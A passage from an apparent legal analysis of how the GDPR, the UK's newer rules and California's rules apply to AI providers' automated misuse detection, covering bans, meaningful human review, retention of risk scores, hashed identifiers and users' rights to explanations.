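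The appeal could reduce or overturn the fine. Sterling notes that this often happens to large European fines on technology companies after years in court. For AI providers, the authority's view of temporary suspensions matters more than the amount. The drivers had already lost income before anyone reviewed their suspensions. If the authority is right, a company therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by suspending people automatically and offering human review afterwards.

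### How much does losing a chatbot matter?

Most people do not earn their living through a chatbot account, so the Uber reasoning only partly applies. A casual user who loses access to ChatGPT can open a Claude account the same day. They lose their old conversations and perhaps the rest of a month's subscription, which is annoying but much less serious than losing a job.

Such a ban may still have a legal effect. Rijo gives cancelling a contract as an example, and permanently closing an account usually ends the provider's contract with the user. On a literal reading, every permanent ban would then meet the last condition of Article 22, however little the user cared about the service. The UK regulator takes a more practical view. ICO's *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?* accepts that a service ban may have a legal or similarly significant effect on some users but not on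 others, for instance if it costs them money or discriminates against them. I find the practical reading more plausible for a free account that someone barely uses, but harder to defend when someone has paid for a year in advance.

A freelance developer whose product runs on the provider's model is much closer to an Uber driver. If the provider cuts off her access, the product stops working and her customers may leave. She can move to another provider, as a driver can move to another platform, but rewriting and testing the product might take her days or weeks. The ICO's *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?* contains a similar example, in which software removes a video by someone who earns most of their income from videos. The ICO treats removing even that one video as significant. Article 22 protects only people, so the developer could rely on it if she trades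 under her own name, but a company with 200 employees could not.

An automatic ban could exclude a disabled user from ordinary activities even if she loses no money, and the ICO lists exclusion as an example of a significant effect. A blind user might use the chatbot to read letters and describe photographs, and someone who has difficulty writing might use it for every email to a doctor or landlord. Other models can do these things too, but the user may have spent months setting up the one that works with her other equipment.

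The provider usually doesn't know which of these people it is about to ban. The video service in the ICO's example can identify the decisions that affect users significantly. An AI provider could look for paid plans and heavy API use, but to identify disabled users it would have to collect or infer health data, which Article 9 restricts. It would be simpler and less intrusive to assume that any permanent ban may be significant and to have a person review it first.

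If the software pauses an account for two hours while a reviewer reads the file, few users will suffer a significant effect, although the developer's customers might notice the interruption. The ICO also considers a "nudge", such as a message asking the user to reconsider, less likely to have a significant effect than a ban or a report to the police.

### What counts as meaningful human review?

The Article 29 Working Party required human review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

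A reviewer's authority depends on what happens when she disagrees with the software. Suppose she can confirm a ban with one click but needs a supervisor's approval to clear the user, and her employer would blame her for missing an attacker but would never find out about a wrongly banned biologist. She has the formal power to reverse the decision, but these conditions discourage her from using it.

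She also needs the conversation, earlier reviewers' findings and some idea of what the classifier reacted to. To judge the biologist, she needs to know enough biology to tell vaccine research from weapons work, or have access to someone who does. The Amsterdam court's remark about qualifications suggests that a provider should keep evidence that its reviewers have this expertise or access to it. Old scores are especially hard to review because Anthropic may keep a score for years after it deletes the conversation behind it.

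Reviewers may also defer to the software without noticing. A provider could reduce this by hiding the score until reviewers have read the conversation and recorded their own view.

Suppose the hypothetical provider's software flags 10,000 accounts a day and recommends banning each one, but only 100 of them (1%) belong to misusers. Ten reviewers each working eight hours without a break would have about 29 seconds per account. Nobody can read several weeks of conversations in that time, so suppose the reviewers approve 99% of the recommendations, whether or not they are right.

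The provider could instead have the software rank the accounts and have the reviewers spend ten minutes on each of the 480 most suspicious. Suppose 80 of the 100 misusers are in that group, and a careful reviewer recognises 90% of misusers and wrongly bans 2% of innocent users. The provider would need 209 reviewers to spend ten minutes on each of the 10,000 accounts.

| | 29 seconds on every account | Ten minutes on the top 480 | Ten minutes on every account |
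|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers needed | 10 | 10 | 209 |
| Misusers banned | 99 | 72 | 90 |
| Innocent users banned | 9,801 | 8 | 198 |
| Recommendations reversed | 1% | 83% | 97% |

The quick review is only nominal human involvement, and it would ruin the service within weeks. Careful review of every account is clearly meaningful involvement, but it still bans more than twice as many innocent people as misusers, because 9,900 of the 10,000 accounts are innocent and the reviewers wrongly ban 2% of them. The same ten people do far better when they look closely at fewer files, although 20 misusers then get no review that day and the reviewers mistakenly clear another eight.

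Accounts outside the top 480 need not raise an Article 22 problem, as long as the provider takes no action against them or only minor measures, such as refusing the particular request. If the software also suspended the other 9,520 accounts until someone could review them, most would stay suspended without ever being reviewed.

A provider can use the reversal rate as evidence only if it knows how often the software is wrong, because honest reviewers will almost always agree with a very accurate detector. To estimate the error rate, the provider could give a random sample of 200 recommendations to specialists, who spend half an hour on each without seeing the score or the first reviewer's verdict. If the specialists consider 5% of them wrong, the true share is probably between 2% and 8%, and a 4% reversal rate among ordinary reviewers would be reassuring. In the quick review above, by contrast,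 reviewers reversed 1% of the recommendations when 99% were wrong. The provider can also slip known false alarms into the queue and count how many each reviewer clears.

Anthropic overturned 10.6% of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026, but this figure does not show whether a person reviewed the accounts before the bans took effect. OpenAI says that a trained reviewer assesses flagged activity in context when it suspects violence, which sounds like meaningful review if the reviewers have enough time. Its GPT-5 documentation does not mention human review before a biology block, so Article 22 is more likely to apply to those blocks if losing access significantly affects the person behind the identifier.

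Proper review also intrudes on privacy. In the ten-minute version, the provider's staff read the private conversations of 400 innocent people every day so that software alone does not decide about them. I think this is usually better for someone who is about to lose an account, but it gives the provider another reason to keep false alarms out of the queue. Proper review is harder in systems that leave the evidence with the business customer. If OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a suspected risk, they cannot check whether the software understood the conversation, so the customer's own reviewers would have to.

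### Can the provider rely on an exception?

The ICO's example of a solely automated decision is a social media service disabling any account whose score for being a bot exceeds a threshold. If such a ban significantly affects a real person, the older UK rules allow it only under an exception, as the EU's still do.

According to the ICO, the contract exception may apply when a service uses automated decisions to enforce the terms its users accepted. The decision must be "more than just useful" but does not have to be absolutely essential. This would greatly help AI providers, whose terms nearly always forbid misuse.

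An EU provider should be more cautious. In the Meta case, the CJEU set a stricter test for when processing is necessary for a contract under Article 6, and Article 22 uses nearly the same wording. A regulator could accept that the provider needs to ban users for misuse but not that it needs to do so without human involvement.

The provider's best argument for relying on the contract exception is volume. The Article 29 Working Party accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to make the first selection. Anthropic bans about 63,000 accounts a day on average, and if many of them are fake accounts opened in bulk, having a person read each file would make little sense. Suspected weapons projects are presumably much rarer, so the provider can have people review them. The contract exception is therefore weakest for the accusations that do the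 most damage to an innocent user. Urgency does not change this much, because briefly pausing the account can stop an attack while someone reads the file.

Blocking the researcher who uses another company's laboratory software raises a further difficulty, because the researcher has a contract with that company and usually none with OpenAI. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", which might include the software company's contract, but OpenAI would still have to show that the block was necessary to perform that contract. Even then, the researcher would have the right to ask for a person to intervene, which is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it cannot unblock an individual identifier.

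In the EU, the exception for automated decisions authorised by law applies only if that law also protects the user's rights. The AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks does not mention automatic bans or set out such protections. Under the ICO's more generous reading of the UK exception, the law need not mention automation if it gives the company a power to act and the company can show that automating the decision is reasonable and proportionate.

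Explicit consent is as unsuitable here as it was as a ground for the profiling itself.

Automated decisions based on special category data must meet an additional test. The provider needs the user's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and must also protect the user's rights. If the classifier labels the doctoral student "Islamist extremism" because she pasted in recruitment leaflets, an automatic ban based on that label would usually fail this test in the EU. Showing the suicidal teacher a helpline number probably does not count as a significant decision, but locking his account because of the same flag might.

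Some automatic actions need no exception under Article 22 because a person has already taken the decision. The ICO gives the example of a tool that removes links to known child abuse material when they match a list that people have checked. Software that recognises exact copies of a known illegal image works the same way. A classifier is more likely to fall under Article 22 because it predicts whether a new image is illegal.

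A rule that bans an account after three weapons-related flags relies on predictions rather than exact matching, even though people chose the number three. Each flag is a prediction, and adding up predictions does not turn them into human findings. Blocking a banned user's payment card is closer to exact matching if a person decided on the original ban. If software decided on it, the card block only carries out another automated decision.

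### Newer rules in the UK and California

The UK has since relaxed its law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which Articles 22A to 22D replaced the old Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that companies may now take significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except where special category data is involved. A service that bans suspected bots therefore no longer has to rely on the contract exception. It must tell users about such decisions, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention.

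The ICO's guidance on profiling tools still explained the old article and its three exceptions, although a banner on the page stated that all the Act's data protection provisions were in force. The content moderation guidance also described the old rules and was marked as under review. A provider that followed either page would be more cautious than the new law requires. This would not harm its users, but the provider could spend effort on an exception it no longer needs.

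Under the new UK rules, a company that relies on recognised legitimate interests, the ground without a balancing test, may not leave a significant decision to software alone. A UK provider that wants to ban people automatically therefore has to use another ground, such as ordinary legitimate interests, which requires a balancing test. The rules also require companies to consider how far a decision rests on profiling when they judge whether a person was meaningfully involved in it.

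California's rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" received final approval in September 2025, and their duties apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved in a decision, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The Amsterdam judges looked for much the same things in Uber's review.

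The Californian rules apply only to decisions about financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare. Access to a chatbot is not on this list, so most misuse bans probably fall outside the rules, even when a developer loses her income as a result. If the rules did cover these bans, the collector might have been able to opt out of misuse detection, because people can often opt out of the automated process for decisions that the rules cover.

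| Automatic permanent ban of | EU | UK since February 2026 | California from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A casual user | May need an exception, because the ban ends a contract | Needs safeguards if the effect is significant | Probably outside the rules |
| A freelance developer | Probably needs an exception | Probably needs safeguards | Probably outside the rules |
| A user labelled an extremist | Needs explicit consent or a public interest law if the effect is significant | Much the same as in the EU | Probably outside the rules |

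### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may also loosen Article 22, though less than the UK has. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 would rewrite the article as a list of situations in which companies may make the decisions it covers. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if the decision could be made with human involvement.

At present, a regulator could object that full automation isn't necessary because the invented provider could hire 209 reviewers to read every file. The Commission's wording would remove that objection. The provider would still have to show that the ban itself was necessary for the contract, and users would keep their right to human intervention.

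The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, wanted to keep more of the existing text. Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May 2026, went back to describing Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, wording that the CJEU has already interpreted as a prohibition. But the draft's preamble kept the Commission's main point, that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have taken it. It also kept the Commission's statement that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the less intrusive one. A preamble guides courts in interpreting a law but does not have the force of an article.

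The Council's next draft did not change the article or the preamble on this point, according to the explanatory table in the Council of the EU's 11 June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026).

Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the member states' ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October without adopting it and agreed on a negotiating mandate for the whole package on 21 October. The mandate (ST 14756/26) is 179 pages long. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. White's summary of the mandate covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but does not mention automated decisions. The June wording may well have survived, but a provider that hopes to rely on the contract exception should check the mandate itself.

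Negotiations on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl reports that Parliament expects to agree on a position in February 2027. The existing Article 22 applies until a final text takes effect.

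## How much of a risk profile may be kept, and for how long?

After a reviewer decides not to ban the biologist, the hypothetical provider still has her conversation, the flag, the score and the reviewer's note. The principles of data minimisation and storage limitation determine how much of this it may keep and for how long. But the GDPR sets no specific retention periods, so the provider must choose and justify its own.

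A company also has to build its retention periods into its systems. Article 25 of the GDPR, which the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) reproduces with some proposed changes, requires companies to process only necessary data by default, including in how much they collect, how long they store it and who can see it. An archive that is cleared only when an employee remembers to do it would not meet this standard.

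The ICO does not suggest retention periods for safety profiling either, but its *How do we define our purposes for profiling and ensure data minimisation?* rules out using data "just in case". A company should also review from time to time whether it still needs the data it uses. In one of the ICO's examples, a social media company runs its fake-account detector only in the dating section, where it has found a need for it. An AI provider could similarly limit a history-based detector to conversations about pathogens or hacking, although the detector would then miss some of the collector's harmless-looking questions.

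### What each record is for

The provider has to apply both principles to each kind of record separately, because it may need to keep a ban record for years but the conversation for only a few weeks.

Conversations reveal the most about a user, so keeping them is the hardest to justify. Once the biologist deletes a flagged chat, the provider needs the text only to review the flag and handle any appeal, and even then it rarely needs everything she wrote. A reviewer may have to read the messages around a question about a toxin, but not last month's conversation about her marriage.

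A flag is useful after review only if it might combine with later flags to show a pattern. If the reviewer finds that the flag was a false alarm, it should stop counting against the user. The provider may still have good reason to record the clearance, so that the next reviewer can see what was already checked.

The provider can recalculate a score from the flags, so it needs to store the current score only while using it to make a decision. It has even less reason to keep past scores.

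Reviewers' notes explain decisions, so the provider needs them for as long as a decision affects the user. The provider can also keep a short note in place of the conversation. For example, a later reviewer can understand a case from the note "Asked about toxin storage, consistent with vaccine research, cleared" without reading the chat.

A provider has to keep a ban record for as long as the ban lasts, but the record can contain very little data. A permanent ban requires a permanent record, which is one reason for the provider to review old bans and lift those it no longer needs.

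### A score that outlives its conversation

Anthropic may keep a classifier's score for five years after it deletes the flagged conversation. The best argument for keeping the score longer is that it reveals much less than the conversation, so it is the less intrusive record to keep if the provider has to keep something.

The provider has to explain why it needs to keep a user's risk score. Totals that are not linked to accounts are enough to measure whether its classifier is improving. If the provider expects a banned user to sue, that could justify keeping the evidence for that ban, but not the scores of everyone it never banned.

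Slow weapons projects are a better reason for keeping scores longer. In the earlier example, a collector flagged once a year on average had an 86% chance of a second flag within two years. Over seven years, the chance would be 99.9%. But a score becomes harder to interpret each year. The provider will probably replace the classifier several times in seven years, and a 0.7 from the 2027 version may not mean the same as a 0.7 from the 2033 version, nor can anyone find out whether the 2027 score was a mistake.

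A long retention period is much easier to defend if a person confirmed the misuse and recorded what they found before the provider deleted the conversation.

### Passenger data and the six-month limit

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a scheme that resembles misuse monitoring, because software assesses everyone to find a few dangerous people whom nobody yet suspects. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to a national unit, which checks the data against databases and pre-set criteria for signs of terrorism or serious crime. The unit kept all the data for five years and masked identifying details after six months. A Belgian human rights association challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive.

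The CJEU accepted keeping everyone's data for the first six months, because this let the unit search for people it had not suspected. After six months, the court saw no connection, even an indirect one, between fighting serious crime and the data of passengers who had raised no concern, so keeping those data any longer was not strictly necessary. The masking did not change this, and the court noted that the authorities could still obtain the full records in some cases.

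The unit could keep a passenger's data for the full five years if objective evidence suggested a risk, such as an automated match that a person had verified. Verification mattered because human checks in 2018 and 2019 showed that at least five out of six people the software picked out were false alarms. Its precision was therefore at most 17%, about the same as that of the two-flag rule in the earlier example. The CJEU did not reject the scheme over these errors, because the scheme had found some real suspects, but held that its suitability depended essentially on people checking the matches properly.

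The Court of Justice of the EU also requires the software's criteria to take account of evidence in a passenger's favour as well as evidence against them, according to its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). The unit may not use machine learning that changes the criteria without human review. When a human reviewer and the software disagree, the reviewer's finding takes precedence, according to Verfassungsblog (2023).

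If the same reasoning applied, the invented provider could keep everyone's questions for a few months to look for patterns across conversations. After that, it could keep only the records of users about whom a person had found something. An unreviewed flag is like an unverified match, so it would not justify years of storage. The ruling would cause Anthropic the most difficulty on this point, because its longer retention periods start with an automated flag.

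The ruling does not bind a provider directly, though. The text of the decision in FRA's *CJEU Case C-817/19* shows that the GDPR does not govern even the unit's own screening. The court was judging legislation against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which allows the state to interfere with privacy only as far as strictly necessary. A company has to pass the legitimate interests test instead, and it can close an account but cannot arrest anyone, so a regulator might allow it somewhat more time.

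Other differences favour a shorter period. The court noted that passenger data concern mainly air travel and that the directive prohibits processing sensitive data, so the records do not give a full picture of someone's private life. A year of chats may well do so. The court also held that only serious crime could justify such an intrusive scheme, so a provider could not cite the ruling to justify keeping everyone's chats to find spammers. The court took the six-month figure from the directive rather than deriving it from evidence about how long terrorists take to plan an attack, and the figure has no special significance for weapons research.

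### SCHUFA and the right to a fresh start

In December 2023, the CJEU decided two joined cases about how long the credit agency SCHUFA could keep data (C-26/22 and C-64/22). German courts can release people from their remaining debts after insolvency, and a public register shows this for six months. SCHUFA copied the entries and kept them for three years, the period set in the credit agencies' code of conduct.

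The court held that SCHUFA could not keep the entries for longer than the public register did. Its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that release from debt is meant to let people take part in economic life again, which is of existential importance to them. Lenders still treated the entry as a bad sign. The German legislature had decided that six months was long enough, after which the person's interests outweighed the public's interest in the information. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court considered legitimate interests the only legal ground available to SCHUFA, and they could not justify a longer period.

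Unlike the passenger ruling, this one applied the GDPR to a private company that kept records to predict people's behaviour. It also shows that an industry code does not make a retention period lawful. If all the large AI companies agreed to keep scores for seven years, each would still have to show that it needed to keep them that long.

But the court could compare SCHUFA's three years with the period the legislature had set for the same information. There is no public register of AI misuse, and no law limits how long a flag may count against a user. Preventing a mass killing is also a weightier interest than helping a bank avoid a bad loan, so a provider could argue for keeping profiles longer in the most serious cases.

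The biologist also has a stronger case than the debtors because her flags were mistakes, while their insolvencies really happened. The court still held that the record of those insolvencies had to be deleted. If an accurate record can become unlawful because it holds someone back for too long, a provider will struggle to justify counting a false alarm against her for years.

### A score that expires

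A provider can make flags count for less as they age instead of keeping them at full weight until a deletion date. For example, each flag might add 1 to an account's score and lose half its weight every 90 days. A flag that is *a* days old would then count for 2^(−*a*/90), and a human review would start when the total reaches 2.

Suppose the classifier flags an account on days 0, 30 and 60. On day 60, the flags count for 0.63, 0.79 and 1, for a total of 2.42, so a review starts. If the account gets no more flags, the score falls below 2 about 25 days later. The provider deletes each flag after about 389 days, when its weight drops below 0.05.

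| Day | Event | Expiring score | Flags on file under seven-year retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First flag | 1.00 | 1 |
| 30 | Second flag | 1.79 | 2 |
| 60 | Third flag, review starts | 2.42 | 3 |
| 85 | Score falls just below 2 | 2.00 | 3 |
| 150 | Score has halved since day 60 | 1.21 | 3 |
| 449 | Provider deletes the last flag | 0 | 3 |

Once a review has started, the provider should finish it even if the score drops. Otherwise, a queue longer than 25 days would clear dangerous users automatically.

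The expiring score greatly reduces the number of innocent people on file. A provider that wrongly flags 10,000 people a year will eventually have about 70,000 of them on record if it keeps flags for seven years, but only about 10,700 if it deletes them after 389 days. Expiry also keeps occasional false flags from accumulating against the same person. A chemistry teacher whose lesson plans trigger a flag every two years would have three flags on file after four years under the seven-year policy, but her expiring score would hardly ever exceed 1.

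Misusers who spread out their activity also benefit. Three evenly spaced flags start a review only if they are no more than about 62 days apart. If the collector triggered a flag every 80 days, his score would reach the review threshold of 2 with his fifth flag, after 320 days. If he triggered one every 90 days, his score would approach 2 but never reach it, whereas a provider that kept flags for years and reviewed any account with three would review his on day 180.

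The score alone also does little to help the biologist. If she triggers a flag every 30 days, her score passes 2 on the third flag and eventually moves between about 3.8 and 4.8. To help her, the provider has to stop counting flags that a reviewer has cleared. She would then have a review after every third flag, about four times a year, which is still a nuisance.

To run this system, the provider needs to store only the latest score and the date it was last updated. When a new flag arrives, the provider reduces the old score for the days that have passed and adds 1. Storing so little makes mistakes harder to correct. If a reviewer finds on day 60 that the flag from day 30 was wrong, the provider should subtract 0.79, but it can calculate that only if it kept the flag's date. Keeping each flag's date for 389 days seems worth the small extra intrusion.

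The law doesn't require a half-life of 90 days. The provider could test half-lives of 30, 90 and 180 days on past cases that reviewers confirmed as misuse, and choose the shortest that finds nearly as many of them as the others. The results would be much better evidence for a regulator than a round number of years. The provider would also have to delete the flags at the end of the retention period, because even a score of 0.01 shows that the classifier once flagged the account.

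### Can a user have the profile erased?

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their data erased if the company no longer needs it or processes it unlawfully. Under Article 21, they can object to processing based on legitimate interests, including profiling, for reasons related to their situation. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. If the objection succeeds, the person can also have the data erased.

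In the retention cases, the CJEU held that SCHUFA had to delete the entries as soon as possible after the six months. If the German court found that SCHUFA could lawfully hold the entries during those months, the debtors could still object, and SCHUFA would have to demonstrate overriding grounds to keep them.

The biologist could object and send the provider proof of her job. Preventing biological attacks is a compelling aim in general, but the provider would have to show why it outweighs her interests when reviewers have cleared her ten times. She might do better to ask the provider to delete the scores and keep the clearances, because if it erased both, her next flag would look like her first.

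The collector might try to use the same rights to reset his score. The provider can refuse to erase flags that it still needs and may lawfully hold, and it has far stronger grounds for rejecting his objection than hers. While the provider considers an objection, a user can ask it to store the data without using them, but Article 18 lets it keep using them to protect other people's rights. If he sent a new request every week, the provider could refuse the excessive ones. The Council of the EU's draft of May 2026 would also let companies refuse requests that they can show were made with an abusive intention.

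A ban would not work if the user could cancel it by asking the provider to erase his data. The provider may therefore keep what it needs to recognise him, the date of the ban, the rule he broke and a date for reviewing the ban. It may also keep the relevant messages while he can still appeal or sue. The provider should delete his other conversations, because it does not need them to enforce the ban or to respond to an appeal or lawsuit.

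The ICO accepts that a service can reuse old bans in a new reputation score. In its example, the new purpose is compatible with the original one partly because users would expect the reuse, the service holds no sensitive data, and it provides human review and appeals. The provider would still need a separate reason to keep a ban in the score after lifting it.

### Is a hashed email address anonymous?

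A provider might replace a banned user's email address with a hash and delete everything else. The hash usually remains personal data, but hashing is still a sensible precaution because someone who steals the list cannot read the addresses directly.

When someone opens an account, the provider hashes their address and checks it against its list of banned users' hashed addresses. If it finds a match, the provider knows this is the person it banned and refuses the account. The hash can enforce the ban only because it singles out one person. If the provider could no longer connect the hashes to anyone, the list would be anonymous, but it could not be used to enforce bans.

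Outsiders may be able to make the same connection by hashing a list of real addresses and looking for matches. A computer that tests a million addresses a second would get through a billion in under 17 minutes. The provider can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, but because it holds the key, the data remain personal data for the provider.

Banned users therefore keep their GDPR rights over the hash, and the provider needs a lawful ground and a deletion date for it. Hashing still helps the provider in the balancing test because it reduces the harm a leak could cause.

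### When a recipient cannot identify the user

The position may be different for another company that receives the hash without the key. *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), decided in September 2025, concerned an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The agency had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, objected that the agency had not told the people who had commented about this.

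The CJEU held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. For a recipient, that depends on whether it has realistic means of identifying the people. The agency that collected the comments could identify the people who made them, so it had to judge its duty to inform them from its own position at the time of collection. That duty did not depend on whether Deloitte, which received the comments, could identify anyone. Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026) adds that the sender still needs a lawful basis for passing the data on, although the recipient's inability to identify anyone counts in favour of allowing the transfer.

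The judgment does not help a provider that only stores its own risk profiles under codes. It might help a university that receives scores under random codes to study false alarms, as long as it receives no conversations that reveal people's identities. It probably helps OpenAI less, because OpenAI can use the laboratory software company's hashed usernames to block individual researchers, and the researchers' requests may contain their names anyway.

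The Commission wanted to write this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data and to set the technical criteria itself. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that the Commission's wording went beyond the court's case law and would significantly narrow the definition, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB and EDPS on EU Digital Omnibus*. In the May draft, the Council of the EU removed both proposals and added Article 29a, which would require companies to consider all the means that they "or another person" are reasonably likely to use to identify someone, including singling out. The EDPB would issue an opinion on when coding effectively prevents anyone but the controller from identifying people, and its chair would have to request that opinion within a year of the law taking effect.

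Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls the new article "worse than useless" because it lets the EDPB define the limits of its own powers. His think tank had supported the Commission's version. In its April note, the Council of the EU defended leaving the interpretation to independent authorities and noted that the opinion would not directly bind companies. Barczentewicz's objection has some merit, since courts can less easily review a non-binding opinion, but the Commission's version would have let a political body decide which data the law protects.

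*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the member states' position of October 2026 also covers pseudonymisation and when someone is identifiable. Under the May wording, a provider's list of hashed addresses would remain personal data, because the provider can still single out each user it banned and the planned opinion concerns people other than the controller.

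## What must a flagged user be told, and how can they contest it?

Suppose the hypothetical provider's software closes any account that gets three weapons-related flags in a month, and in March 2027 it closes the biologist's. The provider emails her that she has violated its usage policy. She has sent the chatbot hundreds of messages about viruses and toxins, so she can't tell which ones caused the ban or what she needs to explain.

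If a banned user uses the chatbot for paid work, nobody reviewed the ban, and the provider relies on the contract exception in Article 22 of the GDPR, the GDPR entitles her to information, correction and human review. The Digital Services Act (DSA) may add further rights.

### What the provider must say in advance

Article 13 of the GDPR requires the provider to tell the biologist, when it collects data from her, its purposes and legal grounds, who receives the data, and how long it keeps them. Providers usually do this through a privacy policy. Article 14 requires much the same for data not collected from her. The CJEU has held that these include data a company generates itself, so Article 14 covers flags and scores.

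The provider does not have to notify a user of every flag. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a general description of the data and their use, and Article 14 has an exception for information that would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, such as the fact that a user's latest question raised his risk score from 0.6 to 0.7. But the exception would hardly justify hiding the monitoring altogether, because a provider that relies on it must still protect users' interests, for example by publishing general information.

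If software alone makes significant decisions, the provider must also disclose this and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, describes how Sweden's regulator applied this rule to the bank Klarna, which it fined in March 2022. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data behind its automated decisions, such as contact and financial information. The regulator wanted the notice to also state the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. By that standard, "we use automated systems to enforce our policies" is too vague. The invented provider should say that its software can close an account without human review, and that repeated weapons-related requests are one reason.

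### What she gets on request

Under Article 15, the biologist can ask for a copy of her data. The provider normally has a month to reply, or three if the request is complicated. It should send her the stored messages, the flags, any score, the record of the ban and the reviewers' notes. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU treated an examiner's comments on an exam script as the candidate's personal data, and a reviewer's comments on a user are hard to distinguish from an examiner's.

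If a colleague reported a flagged user, she may not learn who it was, because her right to a copy of her data must not harm other people's rights. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the EDPB's draft guidelines on the DSA would in most cases let people report illegal content without identifying themselves.

A data export may not fully answer a flagged user's request for her data, because a provider may restrict what banned users can export, as Anthropic does. The provider could reasonably withhold dangerous instructions that the model produced by mistake, since these reveal little about the user. Withholding her flags and scores would be harder to justify, because they are entirely about her.

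Whether she can also demand an explanation may depend on whether a person or software made the decision. Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22, and according to Mike, national courts disagree on whether the duty extends to other decisions. Proper human review before the ban could therefore weaken her right to an explanation. She could still get the reviewer's notes, but in some countries perhaps not an explanation of why the software flagged her.

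### What counts as an explanation?

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on this question. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

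An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought that a woman scored by an agency should receive the data used, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

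The CJEU instead held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but a company must still explain its calculation, however complex. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the woman how much different data would have changed the result.

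It would help the biologist to know that the software had linked three conversations in February about producing a toxin, and that questions about safe storage alone would not have led to a ban. She could then show that the conversations belonged to a vaccine project, which the classifier's formula would not help her do.

The provider may not know exactly why its classifier flagged a user. Mike describes methods that estimate which inputs influenced a decision by studying how the model behaves on similar cases, and notes the criticism that these explanations can omit critical logic. The provider can test an explanation by removing the messages it cites and running the classifier again. If the software would still have closed the account, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, and the provider has not described the procedure it applied.

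Companies can be fined for explaining automated decisions too vaguely. In September 2025, Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 after it gave boilerplate replies to people whose credit card applications its software had rejected, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. In an Austrian case the same month, an energy supplier had rejected a customer within about a minute because of a credit agency's score. The regulator found that both the supplier and the agency had breached their transparency duties. If OpenAI's software blocks a researcher who uses another company's laboratory product, OpenAI and that company might similarly both owe her an explanation.

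### Do explanations teach misusers to evade detection?

The collector has the same rights as the biologist, and knowing the exact rules would help him avoid review. If he knew the half-life and review threshold of the expiring score described earlier, he could space out his flagged requests so that his score never reached the threshold.

The provider can give reasons without giving those numbers. It can tell him that it linked questions from several weeks because together they covered much of what someone would need to make a weapon. He would learn that the provider reviews conversations together, but it should already have told him that in its privacy policy.

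Under the Klarna decision, a provider that automatically bans users after three flags might have to disclose that number, because a fixed rule always produces the same result. Disclosure would do only modest harm, since a misuser could find the number anyway by opening a spare account and counting how many openly forbidden requests it takes to get banned. A provider that wants to keep the number secret could have three flags trigger a human review instead of a ban, because the outcome of a review is not fixed in advance.

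Giving users a copy of their file is riskier than giving them an explanation. If the collector receives a list showing that the classifier flagged three of his 40 questions, he also learns which 37 it missed. The provider could try to limit the list to the category and month of each flag, but the biologist needs to know which of her messages the classifier flagged to defend herself.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a credit agency had refused to disclose more information because of trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company in this position must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

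An AI provider's detection rules may well be trade secrets. The provider could also argue that disclosure would endanger other people and that the GDPR protects "the rights and freedoms of others", although the judgment did not concern public safety. The authority's staff must keep confidential information secret, so the provider can show them the full rules without making the rules public. But the court requires a case-by-case assessment, which would be slow if thousands of banned users asked for their files.

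UK law makes it easier for a company to withhold information. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows this to the extent that disclosure would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. This exemption could cover the half-life and the list of missed questions, but probably not the fact that the provider banned the biologist over toxins.

### When can the provider refuse a request?

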